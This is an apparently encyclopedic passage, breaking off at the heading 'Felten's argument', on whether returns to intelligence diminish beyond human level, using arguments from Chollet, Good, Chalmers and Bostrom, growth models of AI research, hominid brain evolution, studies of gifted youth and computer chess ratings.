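# Diminishing returns to intelligence, and whether a breakthrough could reverse them

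## What it means for intelligence to have diminishing returns

Diminishing returns to intelligence is the hypothesis that gains in intelligence shrink somewhere beyond the human level, so that each further unit of input still adds something, but less than the unit before. The hypothesis matters most for artificial intelligence (AI), where it competes with the idea of an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining process in which AI builds more capable AI, faster each time. People who accept the hypothesis tend to expect machines somewhat smarter than the smartest humans, and much faster. People who reject it often expect machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. Others think that returns do diminish, but that a breakthrough could raise them again. The evidence comes from brain evolution, computer chess, computer chips, mathematics and the internal records of AI companies.

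### Chollet's ball and Good's machine

In a series of posts in March 2026, François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that people wrongly picture it as an unbounded quantity like height. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since more polishing changes little once the ball is nearly round. Noah Smith quotes the posts in his economics blog, Noahpinion.

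Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats intelligence as a ratio of skill gained to experience used. ARC Prize's web page for *ARC-AGI*, the benchmark that came out of the paper, summarizes his definition as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills at tasks it does not know. This ratio has a maximum for the same reason that an electric motor's efficiency does. A motor that already turns 95% of its electricity into motion can improve by only about 5%, however well it is engineered.

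Chollet wrote that smart people fall somewhat short of the maximum, and that machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, though people can get most of these from external tools. It is hard to deny that a maximum exists, at least for a fixed task and a fixed stock of information, but one can accept this and still doubt that humans are already close to it. How close they are is an empirical question, and Chollet's comparison to a ball illustrates his answer without providing a measurement.

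Smith had suggested a similar idea a year earlier, and in his version the returns to intelligence vary by task. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to get lunch. AI will pass Tao at mathematics, but it may never get much better than a thoughtful human at recommending lunch, because there may be little room to improve.

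The opposing argument is sixty years older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than humans can, those would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

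The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt this argument premise by premise and found that it depends mostly on an assumption Good had left unstated, that the gains don't shrink from one machine to the next. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If an AI is 10% more intelligent than its designers, and each successor is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows by a factor of almost 14,000 after a hundred generations. If instead, as Chalmers also supposed, the 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, halving each time, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

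Chalmers considered diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to an intelligence explosion, because they could prevent gains from feeding on themselves at all. He treated an upper limit on intelligence as a separate obstacle and doubted that humans are close to one, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. He gave two replies to the worry about diminishing returns. First, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would still bring some of the effects of an explosion. Second, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design, since Alan Turing gave the world the computer while an average person designs nothing important. The Turing comparison is weaker than it looks, because it shows that ability matters among people facing the same problems at the same time, but not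 whether the next problem will be harder than the last, as a believer in diminishing returns expects. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are scientifically implausible, and that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom, the other philosopher best known for defending the idea, overcame the case for doubt.

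### Three curves

The disagreement between Chollet and Good involves three curves with different inputs and outputs, although it is easy to read it as being about only one. People regularly use evidence about one curve to settle a dispute about another.

One curve relates the research, money and computing put into AI systems to how capable the systems become. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) was referring to this curve in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* when he observed that AI systems are usually easy to improve at first and then become very hard to improve. He also cited the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that the more deeply researchers study a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress.

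Returns can also diminish between intelligence and results in the world, where the ceiling can be real without being a limit on intelligence itself. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, gives the example of checkers. Programmers have solved the game completely, so a more intelligent player could not improve on perfect play. In other fields, chance or missing facts set the limit, which forecasters call irreducible error. Slow institutions can also limit results. Smith's starting point was that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while employment and productivity in the wider economy had hardly changed. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Noahpinion quotes on the same puzzle, blames governance and other frictions. If she is right, the lack of economic change is not evidence for Chollet's view, because AI could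 be getting much more intelligent while people take years to find a use for it.

Smith argues that AI might have very large results even if no single machine ever thinks much better than a clever person. Companies can build more data centres and run more copies, and a computer can hold patterns in its memory that no group of people could share in words.

For Good's argument, the returns that matter are how much a more capable system adds to the making of the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, describes this as the growth rate of cognitive reinvestment. Walsh thought that believers in an intelligence explosion confuse being good at a task with being able to improve one's own ability at it. He pointed out that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had become much better at recognising speech and objects by 2016, but that these gains had not improved deep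 learning itself, which humans had improved by hand. Even Yampolskiy, who disputes most of Walsh's paper, called this probably the strongest of the objections.

Walsh's observation was fair in 2016, but it has dated badly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies. Programming is both a task and a large part of how AI gets improved, so Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving the ability to do it has partly broken down for programming, though not for other abilities. Chalmers had allowed for this by separating a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, from the capacities people care about, such as doing science or making peace. The capacities people care about will explode only to the extent that they rise along with programming, and nobody knows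 how far that is.

Because these curves are distinct, some beliefs that seem to conflict are consistent. Someone can believe that every improvement in AI takes more work than the last and still expect an intelligence explosion, if AI supplies the work and the supply grows fast enough. Someone can also expect an explosion in programming ability but only slightly better election forecasts. Chollet and Good contradict each other only if the maximum level of intelligence is just above human level. If it is a thousand times higher, Good's machines could still improve greatly before reaching it.

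All three curves also need units, and intelligence has no natural ones. Walsh and Chalmers both noticed this problem. Exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so changing the scale can make explosive growth look steady, or the reverse. Chalmers proposed admitting only scales that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements of who is smarter than whom. Economists have mostly replaced intelligence with something they can count.

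### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Much of the debate still uses vocabulary from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives his equation in words, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how difficult that is.

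Anything that raises the top of this fraction or lowers the bottom speeds up progress. AI is unusual because the system can come to supply most of the top itself. Bostrom calls the point where this happens "crossover": beyond it, the system's own work drives its improvement more than outsiders' work does. The reading guide gives an example of how far an ordinary technology is from crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time. Its next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback effect too small to notice.

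What happens after crossover depends on the bottom of the fraction. Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked this out with simple algebra. Let I stand for intelligence, and let optimization power be aI + b, where aI is the system's contribution and b is that of human researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (aI + b) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. But recalcitrance might rise with intelligence too, because the system first collects the easy discoveries and then has to search longer for the rest. Make it rise in a straight line, as cI + d, and the equation becomes

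dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d).

As I gets large, b and d stop mattering, the two I's cancel, and the growth rate settles towards the constant a/c. Intelligence then rises by the same amount each year. If a equals c, a system goes from 100 to 101 in one year and, much later, from 1,000 to 1,001 in one year. It keeps improving itself forever but never explodes, even though it applies more and more intelligence to the work.

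This doesn't decide the matter, as Benthall recognized, because the straight line is an assumption, and a gentler rise in recalcitrance would give faster growth. For a firmer argument, he looked at one ability, prediction, and asked what a system could improve by working on itself alone. It can compute its conclusions from the data more accurately, but never better than perfectly. It can compute them faster, up to the speed of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve the assumptions it held before seeing any data. Any other improvement has to come from new hardware or new data, which come from outside the system. This is a statistical version of Chollet's round ball argument, made eleven years earlier. Like Chollet's, it shows that a bound exists but not how much room is left below it. Most practical methods only approximate the ideal calculation, so that room could be small or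 vast.

### Shrinking gains, with and without a ceiling

People often infer from shrinking gains that progress will stop. Walsh gives a case where this is right. In his example, a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and improves by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, with each gain half the previous one. The system can improve itself infinitely many times, but its intelligence will never exceed 2.

Yampolskiy answered with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Its terms also shrink towards zero, but their sum passes Walsh's ceiling at the fourth term and eventually exceeds any number. Whether diminishing returns impose a ceiling therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

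As mathematics this is beyond dispute. As comfort for believers in an explosion it is thinner than it looks, because the harmonic series grows absurdly slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, and about 272 million to pass 20. If each term were a generation of AI that took a year to build, "without limit" would be true and of no interest to anybody. (Yampolskiy has a further reply, that a smarter system may also find better improvements, so that returns might not diminish in the first place. That is possible. It is also the thing in dispute.)

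Neither series specifies how long each step takes, which matters a great deal. Chalmers traces an argument based only on timing to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and AI does that work, the AI runs twice as fast after the first two years. The next doubling then takes one year, the next six months, and the next three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If Yampolskiy's small gains in intelligence came on a schedule like that, intelligence would also pass every finite level within four years.

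In most fields that researchers have measured, each doubling takes more work than the last, so the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount is weak. The useful question is whether the supply of workers grows faster than the work gets harder.

### The return to research

Economists summarize that contest with a single number. In the simplest case, AI does all AI research and the stock of chips never changes. Efficiency here means how much useful work an AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform. With the chips fixed, doubling the AI's efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers.

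The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles once. For example, r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

The rest follows in a few lines. To double efficiency once, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore costs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled. Divide the extra work by the extra workers, and each doubling takes

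2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 0.7, each doubling costs about 2.7 times as much research as the one before, twice as many workers do it, and it takes about 35% longer. At r = 1 the two effects cancel. At r = 1.3, the cost rises by a factor of only 1.7, and each doubling takes about 15% less time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the schedules look like this:

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | First ten together |
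| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 39 months | 174 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months | 5.4 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient in every row. In the bottom row, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 81 months.

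The research gets harder in every row. Even at r = 1.3, each doubling takes 70% more work than the last. So showing that ideas in AI are becoming harder to find is not enough to rule out an explosion. An explosion is ruled out only if ideas become harder to find faster than AI adds workers to look for them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states the same condition in terms of growth rates. In that version, each extra percent of cumulative research changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent, which is a rise of 0.3% in the bottom row and a fall of 0.3% in the top one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* credits the researcher Ajeya Cotra with the nicknames "foom" and "fizzle" for the two outcomes.

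The earlier arguments can be compared by their values of r. Benthall's straight-line recalcitrance corresponds to r = 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In the argument from computing speed, each doubling takes the same amount of work, which would require r to be infinite. For actual AI research, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty.

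The worked example leaves out a good deal. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a model like this one describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and not strictly an intelligence explosion. The researchers become more numerous, and nothing in the equations makes them any smarter. He thinks that this makes the model something of a lower bound, since AI could also spend its effort on becoming smarter whenever that paid better. (Ord uses the letter r for a different exponent, but the dividing line is 1 on his definition as well.)

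Ord doesn't think anybody in the field believes efficiency will actually reach infinity after 81 months. The model will stop matching reality sooner, as models of exponential growth always do eventually, and what matters is how much progress happens before then. He puts special weight on generation time, which is how long it takes for better AI to produce the next improvement in AI. Efficiency cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless that time falls towards zero. Generation time could limit progress early, because training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and in the bottom row of the table the tenth doubling already takes slightly less than three. From there on, progress at that pace would have to come from improving models after their main training, or from much shorter training runs. Experiments also need chips, which the example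 holds fixed, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. All of these could slow progress even if r is well above 1.

### One-off gains and higher returns

Suppose that in the top row's case, where r = 0.7 and the next doubling would take 12 months, a breakthrough makes AI ten times as efficient overnight. The same chips can now run ten times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes 1.2 months. But r is still 0.7, so each doubling still takes about 35% longer than the one before: 1.2 months, then 1.6, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9. From outside, this would look like an explosion even though progress is slowing. The eighth doubling takes 9.6 months and the ninth almost 13, so after about eight doublings the pace is back to what it was before the breakthrough and is still falling.

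A breakthrough can produce a one-off gain, which raises performance or efficiency once and leaves the return to later effort unchanged. It can also produce a higher return, which makes every later unit of effort yield more. For example, an idea that raised r from 0.7 to 1.3 might not improve efficiency immediately, but each later doubling of efficiency would take 15% less time than the last, instead of 35% more.

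A one-off effect can still be large, even though the underlying return doesn't change. In the example, the eight fast doublings take just under three years, and together with the breakthrough itself they leave AI about 2,560 times as efficient as before. At r = 0.7 without the breakthrough, the same gain would take about 80 years.

The distinction between one-off gains and continuing returns has been in the debate for a while under other names. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low around human level because of "overhangs", stocks of computing power or written knowledge that a new AI could use at once. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would probably have used these up already, and that they are "one-off events" anyway, so the argument for fast growth needs another basis. A more recent model, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence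 explosion be*, has one parameter for the initial speed-up when AI takes over AI research and another for the returns, which determine whether progress then accelerates or slows.

A fizzle and an explosion are harder to tell apart in real data, because the early signs mislead. The tenfold gain at r = 0.7 brings doublings of 1.2 months immediately, while research at r = 1.3, starting from 12 months, needs about fourteen doublings to get that fast. For about the first two years, the r = 0.7 case therefore looks more explosive, even though it is the one that fizzles. Afterwards, the intervals between doublings lengthen in a fizzle and shorten in an explosion, but seeing this requires several doublings measured in the same way.

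Breakthroughs are part of ordinary research, so when economists estimate r from twenty years of history, the estimate already averages in the breakthroughs from those years. A new breakthrough is a reason to raise the estimate only if it is larger than usual, arrives sooner than usual after the last one, or makes later research more productive than earlier research was.

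## The human brain: did evolution stop where returns ran out?

Chalmers thought it would be a coincidence if evolution had just reached the upper limit of intelligence, but one argument for diminishing returns explains why it might have. According to this argument, intelligence was so useful to our ancestors that natural selection would have kept raising it for as long as the benefits of each increase outweighed the drawbacks. If human intelligence has stopped rising, the benefits of further increases must no longer outweigh the drawbacks. That would put people near the point where returns fall off, and it would explain why human intelligence is close to its limit, as Chollet suggests by comparing it to a nearly round ball.

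### The price of a larger brain

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its daily energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. A child's brain uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy at the age when its neurons are forming connections fastest. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. A person with twice as many neurons would therefore need about a fifth more food every day.

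Larger brains also make birth harder, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a wider pelvis would make walking upright less efficient. A gene that improves one mental ability can also harm another or raise the risk of disease. Stimulant drugs may reflect a similar trade-off. They tend to help people with poor attention, but do little for people whose attention is already good, or even impair them.

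### What the stopping point measures

The weak step in the argument is the one from "evolution stopped" to "more intelligence would achieve little". Let n be the size of a brain, c(n) the problem-solving ability it gives, f(c) the surviving offspring that this ability brings, and k(n) the offspring lost to the brain's costs. Selection favours larger brains until

f′(c) × c′(n) = k′(n),

which is the point where a little more brain brings in as many offspring as it costs. For AI, the interesting term is c′(n), the ability that each extra bit of brain adds. But the two sides can balance while c′(n) is as high as it ever was. It is enough for costs to climb steeply, as they do when heads stop fitting through pelvises, or for extra ability to stop producing extra children.

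Natural selection favours better problem-solving only as far as it leads to more offspring. A hunter who already outwits every deer won't hunt any better by being smarter. Even exceptional intelligence may not lead to many children; the mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had one. Inventions also spread to neighbours, who benefit without having the brain that produced them, so the inventor may have only slightly more offspring than they do, even when the whole group gains a lot.

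A larger human brain makes birth harder and needs more food, but these biological constraints don't apply to a data centre. Chips and electricity cost money, but there is no reason for those costs to become prohibitive at the same level of intelligence. Evolution is also a poor designer because every intermediate step has to be useful. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times because few useful steps lead up to it. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it without needing each step to be useful on its own.

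This reply defeats the simple form of the argument, because we can infer almost nothing about c′(n) from where evolution stopped. But the reply doesn't show that c′(n) stays high beyond the human level. To judge that, we would want to know how much extra intelligence was worth while brains were still growing.

### Yudkowsky's argument from the hominids

Yudkowsky looked at how quickly intelligence grew in hominids, by which he means humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. If returns had been falling sharply, each improvement in hominid minds should have taken evolution far longer than the one before. He sees no sign of that, since the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* about 1.8 million. A sceptic can object that these steps don't measure gains in intelligence, and Yudkowsky admits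 that the comparison is hard to quantify.

Yudkowsky's argument from brain size is better. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking had little value, selection would favor using less energy, and brains would shrink. Hominid brains instead grew while their wiring was improving. Yudkowsky infers that the better wiring made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light (the Jevons paradox). That would be a higher return, not just a one-off gain. He adds that this evidence shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

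He also uses a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread, where N is the number of individuals. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 220,000 years. So if each new improvement had brought much less benefit than the last, hominid evolution should have slowed almost to a stop.

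However, this limits the return in offspring, which can differ from the return in problem-solving. Yudkowsky mentions that if hominids preferred clever mates, being slightly cleverer could have brought many more children without much improvement in problem-solving. This possibility deserves more weight than he gives it. Believers in an intelligence explosion rely on the difference between reproduction and problem-solving to answer the evolutionary argument, so they can't ignore it when the fossils seem to support them.

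Yudkowsky concludes from all this that the curve of intelligence against total natural selection was a straight line or slightly steeper. A mind that improved itself would climb the same curve faster and faster. But if the curve is a straight line and a mind's work on itself grows in proportion to its intelligence, the doublings of intelligence never speed up. This is the r = 1 case, with intelligence in place of efficiency. An explosion needs the steeper curve, and Yudkowsky thinks stronger selection for intelligence could explain the apparent steepening.

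### Was language a one-off gain?

Humans have brains a few times larger than chimpanzees' and have achieved vastly more, including reaching the Moon, but much of that difference may have little to do with individual brains. There are far more humans, and language lets them build on each other's discoveries. If language was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, most of the gap is a one-off gain, and a still larger brain would not produce another like it.

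Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously but suggests that people may be only slightly past the threshold, because they share knowledge slowly and badly compared with machines that could copy whole skills to each other. The objector can answer that going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky then points to the printing press, which came long after speech and writing and seems to have brought larger gains than either. He finds it implausible that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold, when others, such as rewriting one's own source code, are easy to see. He concedes that records of growth can hardly settle the matter.

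### Skulls and neuron counts

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles average brain volumes for hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. It gives the chimpanzee average as 405 ml.

| Species | Average brain volume | Specimens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 ml | 6 |
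| *Homo erectus* | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

On these figures, human brains today are 3.3 times the size of chimpanzee brains, a little less than the factor of four that Yudkowsky used.

In the 193 fossils re-examined in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, hominin brains stayed near or below 500 ml until about two million years ago, then grew quickly in *Homo*. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body mass and for how closely the species were related, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to account for uncertain dates and classifications. It found that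 brains grew gradually within each species and faster in later species, with a correlation of 0.74 between a species' date and its rate of brain growth.

Tattersall and his co-authors instead see irregular bursts of brain growth in at least three separate lineages of *Homo*, and they note that the first stone tools came with no increase in brain size. The two accounts disagree about how the growth happened, but neither has it slowing as brains approached their modern size, and on that point the fossils support Yudkowsky.

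The last row of the table is an exception, because brains have shrunk by about 11% since the Ice Age. This doesn't mean people became less intelligent, since better wiring can do the same work with less tissue. But by Yudkowsky's own reasoning, if brains became more efficient and then shrank, extra thinking was no longer leading to more offspring. He allows, with the larger brains of Neanderthals in mind, that this may have happened in very recent evolution. People with the smaller brains also built modern science and industry, which favours the view that much of human success comes from accumulated knowledge.

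Brain volume is a crude measure, and neuron counts are somewhat better. A human brain has 86 billion neurons on average, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. That is about three times as many as a gorilla or an orangutan has, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* found that the human brain still follows the same rules of proportion as other primate brains, so it looks like a primate brain with more neurons.

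More neurons alone are not enough for greater intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. The rest of the brain had about 6 billion, fewer than a human has in the cortex alone.

The neuron counts refute the idea that each modest gain in intelligence needs a vast increase in hardware. People differ from the other great apes in having three times as many neurons, some rewiring, and language. We don't know how much of the gain in intelligence came from the extra neurons, because the other changes happened in the same lineage.

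*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that other apes did not evolve more neurons because they couldn't gather enough energy to support them, and that human ancestors somehow escaped this limit. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* questions the calculation behind this idea because it used feeding rates from ten primates that live mostly on plants, whereas early hominins probably ate more meat and fat. Both papers focus on how the brain was fed, and neither suggests that more neurons would have been useless to a gorilla.

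### Does ability keep paying among people?

If returns to intelligence fell off near the human level, we might expect the very cleverest people to do no better than the merely clever. Psychologists call this the threshold hypothesis. The best-known evidence against it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971 and which has followed more than 5,000 people.

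Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, compared three groups of children selected at roughly the 1-in-100, 1-in-200 and 1-in-10,000 levels of ability. Most had taken the SAT, a test for American college applicants, at 12 or 13, because ordinary school tests are too easy to separate such children. By age 33, about 25% of the first group had doctorates (including law and medical degrees), compared with over 30% of the second, over 50% of the third and about 1% of the US population.

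For the men, average SAT mathematics scores in the three groups were 537, 567 and 729, and the shares with doctorates were 26%, 31% and 50%. The share rose by 1.6 percentage points for every ten SAT points between the first and second groups, and by 1.2 between the second and third. This is at most weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the groups came from different years and regions, and because the measure doesn't count achievement beyond a first doctorate.

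Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, avoided the first problem by comparing people within groups. They took 1,243 boys and 732 girls, all in the top 1%, and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter 20 years later. The top quarter had averaged 620 in mathematics and the bottom quarter 455. The top quarter went on to have more doctorates, higher incomes, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities.

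Patent rates show that much besides measured ability matters. In the 1-in-10,000 group, 14.5% had a patent by their early thirties, compared with about 1% of American adults. But 26.6% of a comparison group also had one. These were graduate students from top science and engineering departments, whom the researchers had chosen for their careers rather than a childhood test score. A second sample at the same level of ability as the 1-in-10,000 group did less well. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) followed 259 people whom Duke University had identified as children. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% had patents.

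A later follow-up of two of the study's groups, after four decades, counted 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles, according to the abstract quoted in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2015). Without a breakdown by ability, these totals don't show how achievement changes as ability rises.

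In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), the largest test in the rest of the population, Brown, Wai and Chabris combined four long-running American and British studies with 48,558 participants. They compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life, fitting a straight line for each outcome and then checking whether a curve fitted better. On average, the straight lines explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people, depending on the outcome type. Allowing a curve explained about another 0.1%. They found no point above which more ability stopped helping, not even at the IQs of 100 or 120 that popular accounts often name.

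This is good evidence against a threshold at 120 and poor evidence about 160, since a representative sample of that size has only about five people at the 1-in-10,000 level. For creativity, Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the research and also found little consistent support for a threshold, though the link itself is weak. They cite a correlation of 0.16 between mental ability and creative achievement. (Wai is an author of the quartile study, the large test and this review, so the three are less independent than they look.)

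The main result on the other side comes from *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which used the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men. Wages rose with ability overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

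The study measured the average ability of people at each wage, so its result does not show that wages stop rising with ability. Suppose wages depend on ability and luck, and luck occasionally brings enormous rewards. The highest earners will then mostly be lucky people of good but unexceptional ability, even if every extra point of ability raises a person's expected wage. One of the researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck probably plays a major role.

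### Beyond the human range

Together, the studies make it unlikely that returns to ability vanish within the human range. It is hard to conclude more than that, because psychologists base IQ scores on how rare a person's performance is. Someone with an IQ of 160 is much rarer than someone with an IQ of 130, but nobody can say whether they are 5% better at solving problems or ten times better. So if income rises in a straight line with IQ, it could still follow a curve of almost any shape when plotted against problem-solving power.

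The rewards are also relative. A university has a limited number of tenured posts, and a patent goes to whoever is first. A scientist who is slightly quicker than every rival may win most of the prizes, which makes a small difference in ability look huge. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann far outproduced average people, though his brain wasn't even twice as large as theirs. Some of that output surely came from ability, but some came from reaching open problems before anyone else, which a million von Neumanns couldn't all do.

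The number of neurons in the cortex also varies only about twofold between people, while an AI company can increase a model's computing power a thousandfold. In a 2013 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that clever adults don't make themselves cleverer, even when they study intelligence for a living, so we shouldn't expect machines to do it either. A reader named Carl replied that people can't redesign their brains, whereas programmers can rewrite software, and this seems right.

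Carl then argued that intelligence rises with the number of neurons and with many separate genetic variants, and that nobody has all the favourable ones. He concluded that a person who did, or who had ten times the neurons, would be far more intelligent than the cleverest human alive. That follows only if the effects keep adding up far outside the range anyone has measured. A tenfold increase in neurons, for example, is larger than the increase from gorillas to people.

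## Computer chess: steady gains far beyond human level, at rising cost

Chess shows what happens to returns beyond the human level, at least for one narrow skill. People have measured how well chess programs play at every stage as computing power increased far more than tenfold, whereas nobody has tested a human brain with ten times the usual number of neurons. Programs passed the best human player in the 1990s and kept improving.

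### From rating gaps to scores

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the gap between two ratings matters. It predicts how the players will share the points in a match, where a win earns one point and a draw half a point. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger player should take 64% of the points. A gap of 400 points raises this to 91%. The formula can also convert a match score into a rating gap.

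### What a doubling of computing adds

A traditional chess program looks ahead through moves and replies, then evaluates the positions it reaches. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, there would be 10,000 lines four moves ahead and a million six moves ahead (counting each player's turn as a move). Good programs skip most of these lines. At great depth, Stockfish, the strongest program, considers only about 1.5 moves per turn, according to the project's FAQ. Even so, each extra move of depth multiplies the computation needed.

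*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more computing power went with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, but this probably overstates hardware's contribution, because programs improved as computers got faster and a regression struggles to separate two rising trends. The paper mentions a study in which a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop processor.

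Even a fixed gain per doubling is a diminishing return. If a second computer adds 73 points, the next 73 points take two more computers, the 73 after that take four more, and the tenth gain of 73 takes 512 more.

At high levels, even the gain per doubling of thinking time shrinks. *Useful data*, a page of test results from Stockfish's wiki, implies that eight times the thinking time added about 390 points in games where each side started with ten seconds, but only 218 when they started with a minute. The gain per doubling fell from about 130 points to 73. Stronger versions also gain less from extra time. In one set of very fast games, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7, from 2016, and about 25 to Stockfish 15, from 2022.

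Part of this decline comes from the rating system. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess and its implications* (2026) reports that top programs draw about 95% of their games, compared with 65–75% for elite humans. Draws pull every score towards 50%. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner has clearly played better, but a score of 58.5% converts to a rating gap of only 60 points. Without the draws, 19–2 would convert to about 390.

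Adam Hair tested the chess program Gaviota at successive doublings and reported in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the decline was much smaller if he left out draws. But leaving them out hides part of the real decline, because a draw may be the best possible result against a nearly perfect opponent.

### Felten's argument

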